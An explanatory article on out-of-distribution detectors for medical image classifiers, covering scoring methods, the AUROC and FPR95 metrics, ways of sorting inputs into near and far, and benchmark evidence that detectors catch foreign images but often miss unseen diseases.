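# Why medical imaging detectors catch foreign images but miss unseen diseases

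## How a detector decides that an image does not belong

Out-of-distribution detection means spotting inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. In medicine the model is usually an image classifier, a program that takes an X-ray, a scan or a microscope slide and returns the most likely conditions from a fixed list. Its test results hold only for images like those it was trained on. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024) warn in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that the classifier can fail silently on other images, returning an ordinary-looking answer with no warning, which can lead to a misdiagnosis. A detector runs alongside the classifier and scores each incoming image on how unlike the training data it looks. If the score passes a set limit, the detector flags the image for a person to check.

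These detectors usually reject a holiday photograph or an image of the wrong organ, but they often accept a correctly taken scan that shows a disease the classifier was never trained on.

### Three images for one classifier

In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on frontal chest X-rays from a public collection labelled for 14 findings. They taught it 10 of the findings and held back the other four: an enlarged heart, a nodule, a mass and a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). They then tested detectors on natural photographs, X-rays of other parts of the skeleton, and chest X-rays that showed the four missing conditions.

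Suppose this classifier receives three images: a photograph of a cat, an X-ray of a knee, and a sharp, well-positioned chest X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung. The cat and knee images are far inputs, which are unrelated to the task. The chest X-ray is a near input because it is the expected kind of image but shows a condition outside the training classes.

Photographs of cats are rare in radiology archives, and Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) object in *OpenMIBOOD* that tests with natural images have limited relevance to medicine. A knee X-ray is a more plausible foreign image. In *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026) built a detector partly to catch limb X-rays uploaded by mistake.

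The third image can turn up without anyone making a mistake, because no training set covers every condition a chest X-ray can show. The *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition that recreated this gap by withholding the labels for six findings: swollen lymph nodes, air-filled spaces in the lung (bullae), goitre, infarction, thinning bone and a curved spine. The organisers then tested entrants on 505 X-rays that each showed at least one of the six. For a second test, they took 159 candidate images from another collection and kept the 79 in which at least two radiologists confirmed the finding.

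### Why the classifier always gives an answer

The 2026 model by Almughamisi and colleagues is an example of how a detector gets from an image to an answer. It was trained on data from a public set of 15,000 chest X-rays with 15 labels, 14 for abnormalities and one for "No finding".

The software first resizes the X-ray to 384 by 384 pixels. Two neural networks then process it side by side, one suited to fine local texture and the other to the layout of the whole picture. Each network produces a long list of numbers, and the software joins the two lists. These numbers, called features, are what the networks compute from the image before the software makes any decision. A single feature may not correspond to anything a radiologist could name.

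For each of the 15 classes, the final decision layer then multiplies every feature by a weight fixed in training and adds up the results to get the class output. A last step converts each output to a number from 0 to 1, which the software treats as a probability.

No step in this chain checks that the picture shows a chest. Once resized, the photograph of the cat is also a grid of pixels, so the model computes features from it, then 15 class outputs, then 15 probabilities. The model has no sixteenth output for "none of these", and its training included no examples for which that would have been the right answer.

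Many classifiers force their probabilities to add up to 1, so the probabilities for lung diseases must total 1 even when the image is of a cat. Chest X-ray models often score each finding separately, since one patient can have several at once. These models can give every disease a low probability, but a doctor would read that result as a healthy chest. When Almughamisi and colleagues gave their model an X-ray of a foot, it returned "No finding".

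*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test suite for detectors on everyday photographs, describes an ideal system as one that does two jobs. It tells whether an image's true label is on its list of known labels and, if so, picks the right one. An ordinary classifier does only the second job.

### A score and a threshold

In the general form that Zhang and colleagues give, a detector consists of a threshold and a rule that gives each image a single score. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector flags the image and sends it to someone who can identify what it shows. Otherwise, the classifier's answer stands. The flag carries no diagnosis, so it is the same for a collapsed lung as for a knee.

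Developers often choose the threshold using only ordinary images. Almughamisi and colleagues ran 400 in-distribution chest X-rays through their model and recorded the highest class probability for each. They set the threshold at the fifth percentile of these values, 0.768, and treated anything lower as suspect. The foot X-ray's highest probability was 0.541, so the detector flagged it. They did the same with three other scores, each with its own threshold. Two also flagged the foot, but the third, which measured how undecided the outputs were on average, stayed within its normal range.

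Their detector flags an image if any one of the four scores crosses its limit. This makes it less likely to miss a foreign image but causes more false alarms. Each limit alone flags about 5% of the ordinary images used to set it, so the four together must flag between about 5% and 20% of them, depending on how many of the same images they flag.

Cao and colleagues also used foreign images to set thresholds. They had 14 groups of images unrelated to the task, and they set the detector up with three groups chosen at random and tested it on the rest. Of the four unseen diseases, they used one for set-up and the other three for testing. They thought it too optimistic to tune and test a detector on the same kind of foreign image, since a developer can collect some examples in advance but cannot foresee every kind that will turn up in use. This limit matters more for diseases than for photographs,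 because anyone can download pictures of cats, but examples of a disease that nobody thought to include are almost by definition missing.

Hong and colleagues distinguish out-of-distribution detection from the general search for pathology, which medical papers often call anomaly detection. A chest X-ray with pneumonia is in-distribution for a classifier that learned pneumonia, however sick the patient, while an X-ray of a healthy knee is out of distribution. A detector also shouldn't flag an image just because the classifier can't tell apart two similar-looking diseases it has learned.

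### Where the score comes from

The scores in common use draw on three sources of information.

Some detectors score an image using the classifier's class outputs. The simplest takes the highest class probability and treats a low value as a warning that the image may not belong. Scores of this kind are called confidence scores.

Others work one step earlier, on the features. A distance score measures how far the new image's features lie from those of the training images, because a foreign image's features are expected to fall where there are none from the training images.

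The remaining source is a separate model of how training images look. One such model, an autoencoder, is trained to compress chest X-rays and rebuild them. If it rebuilds a new image badly, that image probably differs from the training images.

The first two sources need little extra computation, because the classifier computes class outputs and features anyway. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 methods that developers can add to a trained classifier without retraining it, and sorted them by whether they use class outputs, features or a combination. A separate model takes extra time to train, but Cao and colleagues point out that it can also be used when the main task isn't classification.

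### Measuring how well it works

The most common measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution image, where a higher score marks a more unusual image. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every foreign image above every ordinary one has an AUROC of 1. Many papers multiply the AUROC by 100, so 0.90 appears as 90.

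The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. But a detector in use works at one threshold, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from another branch of machine learning, stresses. A second measure, the miss rate at 95% acceptance, is therefore calculated at a single threshold. As *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) describes, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and the miss rate is the share of out-of-distribution images that it wrongly accepts. Lower is better, and papers usually print the measure as FPR95 or FPR@95.

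An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. A hospital tests a detector on 1,000 in-distribution images and 100 out-of-distribution images, of which 50 are far inputs such as cats and knees and 50 are chest X-rays with an unseen disease. Every far input scores higher than all 1,000 in-distribution images. Every unseen-disease image scores higher than 800 of the in-distribution images and lower than the other 200.

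| Images | Number | Ordinary images that each one outscores | Flagged when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far inputs | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Unseen disease | 50 | 800 | 0 |
| In-distribution | 1,000 | – | 50 |

There are 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 ways to pair a foreign image with an ordinary one. The far inputs rank above the ordinary image in 50,000 of these pairs and the unseen-disease images do so in 40,000. The AUROC is therefore 90,000 / 100,000 = 0.90, which most readers would take as the mark of a good detector.

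The hospital sets the threshold above the lowest 950 scores so that the detector accepts 95% of the ordinary images and flags anything that scores higher. The far inputs score well above the threshold. The unseen-disease images score higher than only 800 of the ordinary images, so the detector accepts all 50. The overall miss rate is 50%, and every missed image comes from a patient with a disease that the classifier never learned.

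Separate results for the two groups make the difference clearer. The far inputs have an AUROC of 1 and a miss rate of zero. The unseen disease has a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.80 but a miss rate of 100%. On average, its images look stranger to the detector than 80% of ordinary images, but at this threshold the detector flags an image only if it looks stranger than 95% of them.

Neither measure depends on how common foreign images are. If the hospital receives 10 of them per 1,000 ordinary images instead of 100, in the same mixture, the AUROC stays at 0.90 and the miss rate at 50%, but the staff get 50 false alarms for every five foreign images caught. Gutbrod and colleagues note that models in clinical use mostly see in-distribution images, but their own test sets have the opposite balance. For tissue slides, they compare 251 in-distribution images with out-of-distribution sets that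 average 6,110 images each.

### One abbreviation, two error rates

FPR95 is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, and its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. If in-distribution images are the positives, the threshold accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution images that it also accepts, which is the miss rate defined above. If out-of-distribution images are the positives, the threshold catches 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images that it wrongly flags.

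The invented detector has a different FPR95 under each reading. To catch 95 of the 100 foreign images, the hospital must lower the threshold to the level of the unseen-disease images, and 200 of the 1,000 ordinary images lie above that level. FPR95 is therefore 20%, compared with 50% under the first reading. The AUROC is 0.90 under both readings.

Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complained that papers which cite one another switch between the two readings without saying so. Both conventions were in use by 2018 and still are. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treated in-distribution images as positive, while Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treated anomalies as positive. Zhang and colleagues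 switched from in-distribution to out-of-distribution images as the positives between the first version of their test suite, *OpenOOD* (2022), and the version a year later. Among papers from 2026, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* counts misses, while Almughamisi and colleagues count false alarms. *CLASP* (2026), which tests detectors on chest X-rays, tissue slides and brain scans, also treats out-of-distribution images as positive.

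The choice of FPR95 convention matters most when the value is large. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.88 and an FPR95 of 56% for one method on one set of foreign tumour slides. Depending on the convention, that 56% means either that more than half of the foreign slides would pass undetected or that more than half of the familiar slides would be sent to a pathologist unnecessarily.

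Gutbrod and colleagues describe FPR@95 inconsistently. They write that they treat out-of-distribution samples as positive, but they define FPR@95 by the point at which 95% of in-distribution data is correctly classified, which belongs to the other convention. Their figures must be shares of ordinary images, because the values for individual tissue-slide test sets are whole multiples of 1/251, and there are 251 in-distribution test images. For one distance score on the benchmark's far inputs, they report an AUROC of 0.91 and an FPR@95 of 37%, so a threshold that catches 95% of the foreign images would also flag more than a third of the ordinary ones.

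## What makes an input near or far

To test a detector separately on near and far inputs, researchers need a rule for telling them apart. A cat photograph is clearly far, and a chest X-ray of a collapsed lung is clearly near. A brain scan from the wrong type of machine is harder to classify, and researchers have set the boundary in different places.

The formal definition of "out of distribution" has no degrees, so it can't separate near inputs from far ones. Zhang and colleagues apply it to pairs of an image and its true label. A new source of pairs is out of distribution if, for every share δ below 1, some region contains more than δ of the new pairs and a training pair has zero probability of falling there. Chest X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" meet this condition if the training data had no such label, and so do photographs labelled "cat". Neither group is further out than the other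 under this definition.

The definition of out-of-distribution also includes the label, whereas a detector receives only the image. If a collapsed lung were too small to show on an X-ray, the image and its label would still be out of distribution, but no detector could flag them.

### Three ways of sorting

In 2020 Cao and colleagues set out three categories, based on the mistakes and biases that can creep in as people collect images:

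- Unrelated inputs, such as an MRI scan given to an X-ray model or a wrist X-ray given to a chest model.
- Wrongly prepared inputs, which show the right body part but are blurred, low in contrast, taken from the wrong side, saved in the wrong format or acquired under a different protocol.
- Inputs unseen through selection bias, meaning that the training set left out a kind of patient who exists in real life, above all patients with some other disease.

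An image's category depends on the classifier's training set. Side views were counted as wrongly prepared for a classifier trained on frontal chest X-rays, and frontal views were counted that way for one trained on side views.

Test suites for everyday photographs classify images as near or far by how they differ from the training data. In *OpenOOD*, near datasets differ only by a semantic shift, a change in what the image shows. Far datasets also have an obvious covariate shift, a change in how the image looks. In the later version of the suite, Zhang and colleagues count images with only a covariate shift as in-distribution, since a classifier should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog.

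Gutbrod and colleagues brought this scheme into medicine in 2025, with three classification tasks and three groups of test images for each.

| Task | Covariate-shifted | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find dividing cells in human breast cancer | Same cancer, other scanners | Other cancers, some from dogs | Cervical and breast cells with other stains |
| Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Same operation, with smoke | Other instruments, including robotic ones used on pigs | Bowel polyps, eye surgery |
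| Tell Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing on one type of brain MRI | Another type of MRI, a held-out scanner | Strokes, brain tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

Hong and colleagues had argued a year earlier that the scheme for photographs doesn't suit medicine. They imagine a classifier trained on chest X-rays to tell lung opacity from fluid around the lung. It then receives a CT slice and a poor-contrast X-ray, both from patients with lung opacity. Because the classifier was trained on that label, both images would count as covariate shifts. But it might still classify the X-ray correctly, while its answer for the CT slice would be meaningless.

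Their alternative sorts seven possible changes into three kinds of shift. A different imaging technique or body area is a contextual shift, and software should always reject such an image. A new disease or other new target is a semantic shift. The other four are covariate shifts: changes in viewing angle, image quality, acquisition protocol or patient group. Developers should train a model on widely varied examples of these four, whereas a model usually handles only one technique and one body area.

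Gutbrod and colleagues considered this taxonomy but kept the older one because, they said, the new version doesn't account for some semantic shifts, such as those between species. This objection is only partly convincing. The new taxonomy could treat dogs as a new group of patients, though that would put a dog's tumour in the same class as a change of viewing angle. Gutbrod and colleagues also added a rule to the older taxonomy that a dataset from a different context counts as near if the difference is large enough to expect unreliable classification. This makes the definition depend partly on a forecast, but the forecast is about the classifier's errors and can be made before anyone runs a detector.

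### Near in content, in pixels or in features

Behind these disagreements are three different meanings of "near".

Two images are near in clinical content when they show the same or related conditions. A doctor can judge this without knowing anything about the model.

Two images can also be near in pixels. Taken literally, this means that their brightness values match point by point, which is too strict to be much use. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues point out in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) that a plain pixel distance can identify only nearly identical images. If a patient stands slightly to one side, many pixel values change even though the diagnosis is the same. A looser version compares overall brightness, texture and layout.

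Finally, two images can be near each other in the model's feature space, and retraining the model can change how near they are.

Two images can be near each other in pixels but far apart in features, or the reverse. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) gives an example of each. An adversarial image, altered to mislead a model, looks almost identical to the original but produces drastically different features. Adding a few black pixels to an image creates an obvious flaw but hardly changes the features.

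Some images in the benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues contain surgical smoke. Light smoke often drifts across parts of the picture that contain no instrument. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that a model trained to name instruments encodes very little of this smoke, and that a model trained to name organs would probably encode more. If so, the same smoky frame could be near for one model and far for the other.

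### Five hard cases

The table applies each group's rules to five awkward images, including some that the authors did not discuss themselves.

| Image | Cao and colleagues | Gutbrod and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain CT given to an MRI model | Unrelated | Near | Contextual shift |
| Child's chest X-ray given to an adult model | Wrongly prepared | Covariate-shifted | Covariate shift |
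| Dog's tumour given to a model for human tumours | No clear place | Near | Covariate or semantic shift |
| Healthy scan from a new machine | Wrongly prepared | Covariate-shifted | Covariate shift |
| Unseen disease beside a known one | Unseen through selection bias | Near | Semantic shift |

Gutbrod and colleagues used CT scans of people from the same study that supplied their MRI scans. A person's correct label, healthy or Alzheimer's, doesn't depend on the type of scan, so the CT is near in content. It is far in pixels because CT and MRI record different physical properties of tissue. Its features may also differ from those of MRI scans, since brain shrinkage, one of the signs used in diagnosis, is harder to see on CT. Under the rule for photographs, the unchanged label would make the CT in-distribution, which is hard to defend for a model that wasn't trained on any CT scans.

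Cao and colleagues group children's chest X-rays with wrongly prepared images, although the radiographer may have done everything right. Hong and colleagues treat children as a new group of patients, along with adults who have implants when the training patients had none. The content of a child's X-ray can be near the training data, since pneumonia in a child is still pneumonia. The pixels are fairly near too, because the view is the same even though the body is smaller. Whether the features are near depends on how much body size affects what the model computes, which nobody can tell from the picture.

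The classifier sorts small crops of tissue into dividing cells, cells that only look like they are dividing, and everything else. A dividing cell from a dog therefore has a correct label, and the image is near because the species and the cancer are new. One group of dog tumours came from a different scanner and institution, so a detector that flags them may be responding to the scanner. A cleaner test uses another human cancer from the original scanner and institution. The method that had separated the dog tumours almost perfectly did much worse on this test.

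In a healthy scan from a new machine, the content hasn't changed, the pixels have changed somewhat, and the features may or may not have changed. Gutbrod and colleagues created this case by holding back every scan from one MRI machine. That machine had stored its images in an unusual orientation, so they realigned the images first to keep the test from being too easy.

Zhang and colleagues want an ideal system to accept such an image and classify it. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag it, because hospitals often lack the data to make a model reliable on every machine. Flagging the image therefore counts as a false alarm in Zhang and colleagues' test and a success in Gutbrod and colleagues' test.

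Suppose an X-ray shows both pneumonia, which the model was trained to recognize, and a collapsed lung, which it wasn't. The answer "pneumonia" is correct but incomplete. The definition for photographs assumes one label per image, so it doesn't cover this case. Hong and colleagues do cover it, because they count any image that contains a new class as a semantic shift. The image's pixels are close to those of other pneumonia X-rays, and its features may be close too, since the model was trained to respond to pneumonia. Winkens and colleagues define near inputs more broadly and include patients with atypical combinations of diseases, which could apply even when the model was trained on each disease separately.

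Only the last of these five is clearly near in the same sense as the X-ray of a collapsed lung. Readers may therefore learn little about unseen diseases from a result for a mixed "near" group unless they also have separate results for each dataset.

### Unseen diseases and rare subtypes

An unseen disease has no correct label on the model's list, so any label the model gives is wrong, or at best incomplete if the patient also has a listed disease. A rare subtype is an uncommon form of a listed disease, so a correct label exists. The model may still give that label, though it may make more mistakes than usual.

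Whether a scan shows an unseen disease or an uncommon subtype of a known one depends on how finely the developer has divided the model's list of diseases. Hong and colleagues describe a model that outlines lung damage from COVID-19 on CT scans and was tested on damage from bacterial and fungal pneumonia. Fungal pneumonia is an unseen disease for that model, but it would be an uncommon subtype for a model with a single "pneumonia" label, and that label would be correct.

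Everyday photographs offer a close parallel. Winkens and colleagues trained a network on ten classes, including cars, trucks and dogs, and then showed it classes from another collection. The detector's worst failures included a picture of cattle that it matched to "dog" and a pickup truck that it matched to "truck". It scored both as more typical than almost every test image from the original ten classes. "Dog" is clearly wrong for cattle, but many people would accept "truck" for a pickup truck. The test treats pickup trucks as a new class, so it counts both images as missed out-of-distribution images.

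A medical benchmark that counts rare subtypes of known diseases as unseen diseases would have the same problem, because some of its recorded misses would be images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Catch-all classes also make it harder to say whether an input is near or far. The surgical model has a class for frames without an instrument, and Gutbrod and colleagues use 1,000 pictures of bowel polyps as one of its far datasets. Only ten of these contain an instrument, so "no instrument" is correct for the other 990, even though the model was never meant for images of the bowel lining. "No finding" on a chest X-ray, however, is false for a patient with an unseen disease.

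### Does "near" just mean "hard to detect"?

If researchers call an input near because detectors struggle with it, detectors will do worse on near inputs than on far ones by definition.

This objection is correct for some well-known tests. Zhang and colleagues use "near" interchangeably with "hard", and "far" with "easy". When they built tests around ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they found the classes too varied to separate near from far clearly by content, so they grouped the foreign datasets by how well detectors performed on them. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reuse these groups and state that the split is based on detection difficulty. A gap in detector performance between near and far datasets on ImageNet is therefore not independent evidence of anything.

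The objection is weaker for tests built around CIFAR, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, where Zhang and colleagues sorted the inputs by content. They counted pictures of other objects as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far.

Results from Park and colleagues allow a comparison of the two kinds of grouping. They measured how sharply a model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, curves when its parameters change slightly. With the 10-class collection, their measure of the steepest curvature averaged about 200 for in-distribution images, 1,230 for near ones and 3,420 for far ones. With ImageNet, the averages were about 700, 1,170 and 1,970. Curvature increased from in-distribution to near to far in both cases, so sorting by difficulty can't be the only reason for the pattern.

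However, sorting by content can mix changes in subject with changes in appearance. Digits and textures differ from the training photographs in both ways, and *OpenOOD* includes both in its definition of far. A gap in detection between the near and far groups could therefore come from either change.

The medical tests address the circularity objection more directly. Cao and colleagues created their unseen diseases by removing four findings from the training labels, a choice that doesn't depend on any detector's score. Gutbrod and colleagues sorted datasets by what they show and how they were made. Under rules like these, far inputs could be harder to detect than near ones, and this happened on the surgical images, where 19 of the 24 methods had a lower AUROC on the far inputs.

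Tuning the methods on near images may have contributed to that reversal. But the simplest confidence score, the highest class probability, has no settings to tune, and its AUROC was still 0.50 for near inputs and 0.33 for far ones. The catch-all "no instrument" class probably contributed too, since the model gave the polyp pictures higher scores for that class than it gave ordinary surgical frames. Even so, the reversal shows that far inputs are not by definition easier to detect than near ones.

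### A measure of nearness

Winkens and colleagues proposed replacing the near and far groups with a number, the confusion log probability. It measures how easily classifiers trained on labelled examples of both known and foreign images mistake the foreign ones for known ones.

The calculation begins with two labelled collections, one with the known classes and one with the foreign classes. The researchers train several classifiers, five in their own experiments, on both collections together. They then give the classifiers foreign images held back from training. For each image, they add up the probability that the classifiers assign to all the known classes and average it over the five. They average again over all the foreign images and take the logarithm:

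confusion log probability = log (average total probability given to known classes)

A value close to zero means the classifiers often mistake the foreign images for known ones, so the images are near. A large negative value means the classifiers hardly ever make this mistake, so the images are far.

With the ten-class collection as the known set, leopards scored −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. If the logarithm is natural, the classifiers assigned the known classes about 15% of the probability for leopards and about 0.5% for oak trees. This is consistent with the known classes, which include cats and dogs but nothing like a tree. House numbers ranged from −12.1 to −7.6.

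The measure reduces the circularity because it doesn't use a detector. The classifiers behind it are trained on labelled leopards, which a detector doesn't have. The measure and the detector are still not fully independent, since both rely on neural networks that may miss the same details. According to the paper, the kind of nearness it captures is visual similarity as measured by classifiers, rather than similarity of meaning or of raw pixels.

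Calculating the number requires labelled examples, so a hospital could not do it for a disease that nobody has thought of. A benchmark with withheld diseases has those examples, so the number could help explain why a detector missed a case there. If classifiers trained on labelled collapsed lungs still confuse them with the known findings, the X-rays may contain too little visible evidence. If those classifiers easily tell them apart but the detector still accepts them, the evidence is in the image, and the problem is in the original model's features or the score.

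## How large the gap is in tests

In the 2020 chest X-ray tests by Cao and colleagues, many detectors detected unrelated images adequately, but none recognised the four held-out diseases significantly more accurately than guessing. Guessing would be right half the time, because the test sets held equal numbers of ordinary and foreign images. Gutbrod and colleagues count 16 detectors in that study, of which eight work on an already trained classifier and eight need extra training.

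Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second classifier, trained on side-view chest X-rays from another public collection. Again, no detector did better than guessing on the held-out diseases. When they plotted an autoencoder's features in two dimensions, unrelated and wrongly prepared images formed separate groups, while X-rays of the held-out diseases were mixed in with the ordinary ones.

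The held-out diseases came from the same collection as the ordinary images, so a detector couldn't succeed by detecting a different hospital or file format. Each detector also received examples of one held-out disease during set-up, but still failed on the other three.

Accuracy is a harsher measure than the AUROC because it depends on where the threshold is set. In the invented hospital example, the detector flagged 5% of ordinary images and no images of the unseen disease. On a balanced test its accuracy would be 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing, even though its AUROC for that disease was 0.80. A detector's score can therefore still carry information about a disease when its accuracy is at chance level. But these detectors, set up roughly as a developer would have to, gave no useful warning.

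The finding is also limited to chest X-rays. For photographs of the retina, Cao and colleagues took the images of the unseen disease, glaucoma, from a different collection than the ordinary images. For tissue slides, they found no suitable images of an unseen disease.

### Twenty-four detectors on three tasks

Five years later, Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 detectors on their three tasks, which use breast cancer tissue, surgical images and brain MRI. The table gives the AUROC of five of the detectors on near and far inputs.

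| Detector score | Tissue, near | Tissue, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain MRI, near | Brain MRI, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Highest class probability | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
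| ODIN | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The first three are distance scores. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of a close training image. Mahalanobis distance measures how far they lie from the average of the closest class, and it takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

squared distance = (f − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − m)

Here f is the list of the image's features, m is the class average, and S describes how the features vary, both individually and together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and an image is 5 units from the average on both. The first feature adds 25 to the squared distance, but the second adds only 0.25 because it often varies by that much.

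The all-layer version combines distances from every stage of the network, including the early stages that respond to edges and colours. The other two rows give confidence scores. ODIN alters the image slightly and rescales the class outputs before taking the highest probability.

On the tissue task, all 24 detectors had a lower AUROC for near inputs than for far ones. The difference ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, with a median of 0.25. The detector that uses the highest class probability had a usable AUROC of 0.81 on far inputs but only 0.56 on near ones, not much better than chance.

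Last-layer Mahalanobis distance wrongly flags 37% of ordinary images when it is set to catch 95% of the far images. Catching 95% of the near images would raise that to 84%, averaged over the seven near datasets, so a pathologist would have to check most images by hand.

The gap appeared even though Gutbrod and colleagues tuned the adjustable detectors on examples from the near datasets, which gave the near inputs an advantage. But the tissue results show only that detectors struggle with unfamiliar tissue that resembles the familiar kind. This is similar to the problem of an unseen disease, but not the same, because a dividing cell from another cancer still has a correct label.

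Results on brain MRI are less uniform. The far inputs were easier for 22 of the 24 detectors, and the gap for the highest class probability was about as wide as on tissue. The best distance scores showed almost no gap because their results were close to 1 on both groups. The far group came from only 30 heart scans and 20 abdominal scans, some of which Gutbrod and colleagues set aside for tuning. A perfect score on so few scans is less impressive than it looks, but it is plausible because heart scans look very different from brain scans.

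### Surgical images reverse the order

On the surgical task most detectors did worse on the far inputs, and the separate datasets help to explain why. For last-layer Mahalanobis distance they were:

| Images | Group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery with other instruments | Near | 0.58 |
| Bowel surgery | Near | 0.76 |
| Robotic surgery on pigs | Near | 0.95 |
| Bowel polyps | Far | 0.40 |
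| Eye surgery | Far | 0.63 |

The robotic surgery on pigs raises the near group's average to 0.76. The gallbladder operations, the closest match to the training images, scored 0.58 and were harder to detect than eye surgery. So for this detector, part of the reversal comes from having one easy dataset in a varied near group. The detector still failed on the polyps, which it ranked as more ordinary than the surgical frames it was supposed to accept.

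That explanation doesn't work for the highest class probability, which was worst at catching the least familiar images. Its AUROC was 0.62 for the gallbladder operations, 0.54 for bowel surgery, 0.35 for the robotic instruments, 0.28 for polyps and 0.37 for eye surgery. Catching 95% of the robotic images would have meant flagging every ordinary image in the test.

The ordinary test images may have lowered every AUROC on this task. All 427 came from a single operation, and the classifier had trained on four others. If that patient's anatomy or the lighting was slightly unusual, the detectors would have scored the ordinary frames as more abnormal. That effect wouldn't by itself make polyps harder to detect than other instruments.

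Detectors usually catch foreign images, but how reliably they do so depends on the score and the task. A poorly matched score can miss an entire class of obviously wrong images. A classifier with no detector can't reject even those, as happened when the chest X-ray model received an image of a foot.

### Lung and brain tumours under the microscope

The 2026 study *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* shows a clear gap between detecting foreign images and detecting unseen diseases, but also has some of the best results for unseen diseases. It tested more than 14,700 slides, and for most of them the known classes were two common types of lung cancer.

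The ZIO detector starts from a large model that others had trained on pathology images paired with text. This model turns both slides and phrases, such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma", into lists of numbers that can be compared. For each known cancer, ZIO blends the numbers from one example slide with those from the written descriptions, in equal parts. It flags a new slide if its similarity to the closest blend is too low.

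Slides prepared with a different stain were almost perfectly detectable, with an AUROC above 0.999. The AUROC was 0.87 for rare lung cancers, such as small-cell and large-cell carcinoma, which count as unseen diseases because neither of the model's two labels is correct for them. The five strongest competing detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.80 on the same cancers.

Between these extremes, inputs that differ more from the known classes are not always easier to detect. The researchers tested adenocarcinomas, cancers that form gland-like structures, from the breast, colon and pancreas. They called these "near" because one of the two known lung cancers is also an adenocarcinoma and looks much the same under a microscope. The "far" inputs were cancers of the brain, skin and womb. ZIO's average AUROC was 0.97 for both groups with features computed from the whole slide.

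With features computed from small tiles of the slide, the averages were 0.91 for the near group and 0.97 for the far group. The slides and labels were the same in both comparisons, so the gap depends partly on which features the detector receives. In discussing a later experiment, the researchers suggest that tiles may lack the wider tissue context needed to tell similar tumours apart.

An unseen disease that is difficult for one detector can be fairly easy for another. On non-cancerous lung conditions such as inflammation, scarring and fluid, ZIO scored about 0.97, much better than on the rare cancers. Three of the five competing detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.74 on these conditions, worse than on the rare cancers.

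The strongest evidence against a large gap comes from a study of brain tumours. The researchers used seven rare tumour types as the known classes and treated 118 other types as foreign. ZIO reached an AUROC of 0.93 with whole-slide features and 0.75 with tiles. This is a much fairer test of unseen diseases than most, because every slide showed a brain tumour and came from the same collection.

The single average doesn't show which diseases the detector missed, or whether a few types account for most of the errors. The 118 types include lymphomas and meningiomas as well as tumours closer to the known seven. The detector scored 0.97 on each of two subgroups, so the remaining types must have been harder on average.

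### When the dataset gives the disease away

Researchers rarely have one archive that contains both the training conditions and enough images of an unseen disease, so they often take the unseen disease from another public dataset. That dataset usually comes from different scanners, settings and processing, which leave traces in every image. A detector can then separate the two groups of images without responding to the disease.

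This problem, known as confounding, affects the brain MRI results above, where five distance scores had near-OOD AUROCs over 0.95. Gutbrod and colleagues held back scans from one MRI machine, and those scans show how strongly the detectors respond to a change of machine alone.

| Distance score | Strokes | Brain tumours | Other scanner, same conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
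| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The detectors separated a new scanner from the familiar ones about as well as they separated strokes. An AUROC of 0.95 for strokes is therefore not evidence that the detector responds to strokes. It may, but a detector that picked up scanner differences and not strokes could have scored the same.

Gutbrod and colleagues tried to reduce such differences by bringing the stroke scans to the same resolution as the training scans, removing the skull from both with the same software, and leaving out four groups of stroke scans with poor image quality. However, another team had processed the tumour scans before their release. All five distance scores reached 1.00 on CT scans of the brain, the remaining near dataset.

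The all-layer Mahalanobis score deserves particular caution because a fitting step sets its weights using foreign examples as well as ordinary ones. Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading. On tissue, its near average was 0.92, but it scored only 0.72 for a human cancer from the original scanner and laboratory.

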